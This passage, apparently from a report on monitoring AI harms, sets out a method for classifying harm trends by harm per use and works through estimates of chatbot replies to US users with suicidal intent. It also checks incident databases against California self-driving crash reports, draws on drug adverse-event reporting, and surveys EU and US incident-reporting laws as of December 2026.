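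The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement, such as mandatory crash reports. If there isn't one, the analyst can combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should not give an estimate.

Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per use, and the two trends together put the problem into one of four categories:

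| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

If either trend is unclear, the problem is unclassifiable. The categories describe the direction of change, not the amount of harm. A problem can be "mitigating" while harming more people every year, as when a chatbot's failure rate halves but its use triples.

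The method often gives no answer for deliberate harms, because attackers don't report their attempts. It couldn't classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio). Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. But nobody knows how many people saw a deepfake scam and ignored it, so the success rate of these scams could have gone up or down.

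### Conversations about suicide and self-harm

The main worked example is about US users who sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated this number indirectly because no source reports it. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the 18% who were in the United States, and scaled up using ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. From OpenAI's published test results, they estimated that replies were undesired 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

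| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with undesired replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Undesired replies per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | down by 44% |

The result is "mitigating", although the total rose by about two thirds. It depends on several assumptions:

- OpenAI's rates apply to every other chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers.
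- The 0.15% figure, published in October 2025, was the same throughout both years.
- Each user with these signs in a given week counts as one conversation, even if they had several or continued the same one from the week before.
- Chatbots reply to real users as well or as badly as they do in OpenAI's difficult test conversations.

The last assumption matters most, because the fall in harm per use comes entirely from the test results. The 0.60 for 2024 is the assumed 60%, and the 0.33 for 2025 is an average of that year's three rates, weighted by use. If undesired replies were ten times rarer in ordinary use, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, but the trend would be the same. OpenAI separately estimated that undesired replies fell by 65% in real use, which gives some support for a fall, though only for ChatGPT.

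Other chatbots may not have improved at the same time. If they stayed at 60% and made up about 40% of use after July, the 2025 total would be roughly 5.3 million and the rate 0.44. That would still count as "mitigating", but the total would have more than doubled.

The yearly total rose sharply even though the problem was shrinking by the end of 2025. On the original assumptions, about 31,000 people a week received undesired replies in January 2024. The number rose to roughly 150,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 29,000 in December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

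They also estimated how confident to be in the classification. They assumed the true harm figures were probably between half and twice their estimates, and the exposure figures were probably within a factor of 1.5. Harm per use would fall in about 82% of random draws from these ranges, rise in about 14%, and be too close to call in the rest. The method then moves some of this weight to "unclassifiable" because the direction is uncertain. The final weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

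The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that chatbots became safer per use. The ranges are also rough judgements. The calculation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure. If they had overestimated the number of users in one year by 50%, harm and exposure for that year would both be 50% too high, and harm per use would not change.

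### Harm averted

The "harm" in this example is an undesired reply, which may not lead to any injury. Mengesha and colleagues write that a full analysis should also subtract any harm that AI prevents by displacing other causes of harm, which their estimate doesn't do.

Counting the harm that conversations prevent could reverse the conclusion. Between 2024 and 2025, conversations with undesired replies rose by 1.6 million, while other conversations rose by 6.4 million, from 1.6 million to 8 million. If each of the other conversations prevented more than a quarter of the harm that each undesired one caused, the growth did more good than harm.

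That comparison assumes these people would otherwise have had no one to turn to. If many of them would have called a helpline or told a friend, the net effect could still be bad.

The incident databases add little to this estimate. The OECD's database had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but most were duplicates or general stories about the problem. After the researchers removed these, one suicide remained for 2024, and three incidents in which four people were harmed remained for 2025.

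In the AI Incident Database, the matching entries described 2 cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters. A company that publishes an estimate can therefore make its product look thousands of times more dangerous than the product of a company that publishes nothing.

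### Checking a database against mandatory reports

Researchers need a more complete record of real events to check how well a news-based database tracks them. California has such a record for self-driving cars. Companies that test them on public roads must report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year, or face penalties.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database listed at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

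The researchers also used each record to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.062$$

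Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the database was almost useless for identifying the phase. (The paper describes the period as 85 months, but its dates cover only 74, so the exact figures may need correcting.)

The test was hard for the database because it had no incidents in 54% of months. The researchers put these months in a "no evidenced occurrence" phase that never appeared in the state's record. In the other months, the two records agreed about 33% of the time, compared with 21% expected by chance. The kappa was about 0.15, which is better than for all months together but still poor. With so few incidents a month, even a random sample of collisions would follow the state's count only loosely.

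The researchers also used the state's mileage figures to calculate incidents per million miles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, this rate seemed to fall, while the database's monthly count of incidents stayed flat. They conclude that the number of incidents is explained by more driving rather than greater danger. But the fall in the rate could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so the data don't establish that the cars became safer.

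Reading the reports in the database may reveal more than statistical modelling does. From the reports, the researchers identified when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California and when Cruise stopped operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. These events matched two of the most important changes in the state's record. But the researchers had already analysed that record and knew the industry's history. A fairer test would give the reports to experts who hadn't seen the state's data.

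National crash reports give a clearer result. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 US incidents involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that cars using these systems drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so incidents per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5.

The mileage for 2025 is uncertain because it depends on Waymo's share of all self-driving miles, which was taken as the average of two estimates, 49% and 68%. Using only one of these estimates would give a rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, both below the rate for 2024. To find out whether self-driving cars reduce harm overall, we would also need to know how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same trips.

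### How drug regulators use incomplete reports

Drug regulators have long worked with incomplete reports of side effects. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of system adverse event reporting, in which an authority collects reports of harm from companies, professionals and the public. The system is passive because the authority waits for reports instead of looking for cases. It can reveal rare harms that testing missed, but it can't show how often they occur.

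One common method partly avoids the need to know how many people took a drug. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the share for all other drugs. The same method could work for chatbots. Suppose that a regulator has 200 reports about one companion app, 40 of them about self-harm, and 2,000 reports about other chatbots, 100 of them about self-harm. The proportional reporting ratio is

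$$\text{PRR} = \frac{40/200}{100/2{,}000} = \frac{0.20}{0.05} = 4$$

If the app's users doubled, its reports of every kind would probably double too, and the ratio would stay at 4. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, not proof of harm. A widely publicized lawsuit over one suicide could lead many users to report self-harm on that app and raise the ratio even if the app hadn't changed. An app that caused many kinds of harm equally often could still have an ordinary ratio for each.

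Drug regulators have other advantages. They usually have randomized trials from before a drug's approval, and prescription records to estimate how many people took it. Chatbots change more often than drugs do, so AI incident reports would also need to include the model version.

Gailmard and colleagues recommend at first requiring companies to report only severe, narrowly defined events, with voluntary reports for everything else. They argue that broad or vague requirements could discourage companies from taking part or flood the authority with poor reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), by Wei and Heim, discusses near misses, where something went wrong but nobody was hurt. Near misses are usually more common than injuries, so they could show a problem sooner.

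A mandatory reporting system limited to severe events is sensible for detecting disasters, but it would miss a small rise in loneliness among millions of people, as Rose's high-risk strategy would. For harms that are very common or too private to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from companies instead.

### What companies must report

Lawmakers have started to require reports about AI, but mostly for severe events or a few companies. The main rules, as of December 2026, are these:

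| Law | What companies report | To whom | Public? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | No duty to publish | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
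| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents at frontier developers | State Office of Emergency Services | Individual reports confidential | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals by companion chatbots | State Office of Suicide Prevention | Yes, on the office's website | First reports due July 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents at frontier developers | The state | No duty to publish | Begins in January 2027 |

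Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models that the EU considers a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and what they are doing about them. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The form follows the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act.

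In September 2025, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) page gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, delayed the main rules for high-risk systems. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), those rules now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

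The amendment didn't delay Article 73 itself, as the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. The reporting duty therefore applies, but companies probably have little to report while the rules that define high-risk systems are on hold. Even once those rules apply, the law will generally cover systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly.

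Article 72 could eventually provide better data, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting information after release. The European Union's amendment gives the Commission until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The Code of Practice has a similar measure for general-purpose models. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how companies should analyse what they collect, so two companies could monitor the same harm and produce figures that aren't comparable.

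SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only a few developers and focus on catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. SB 53 normally gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. SB 53 also requires the state to give its legislature an anonymized summary each year from 2027. One user's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would usually fall outside both laws, although a death linked to one of the most capable models could count as a serious incident under Article 55.

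SB 243 comes closest to measuring everyday harm, but it has operators report how often their chatbots refer someone to a crisis service. If an operator reports 100,000 referrals one year and 150,000 the next, a larger share of its users may be in distress, it may have more users, or its software may have become better at recognizing people who need help. Readers can't tell from the count alone whether the increase is bad news, as in the first case, or good news, as in the last.

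Sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature. Despite these laws, the report finds a lack of incident reporting and independent safety testing for commercial chatbots.

New reporting duties will also make trends harder to interpret at first. When the EU's high-risk rules begin to apply, the number of reports will rise from almost zero, even if the systems are no more dangerous than the year before. California's rules for self-driving cars reduce this problem by requiring companies to report mileage as well as collisions. None of the AI laws in the table requires companies to publish comparable figures for chatbots, such as the number of users or conversations behind each year's reports.
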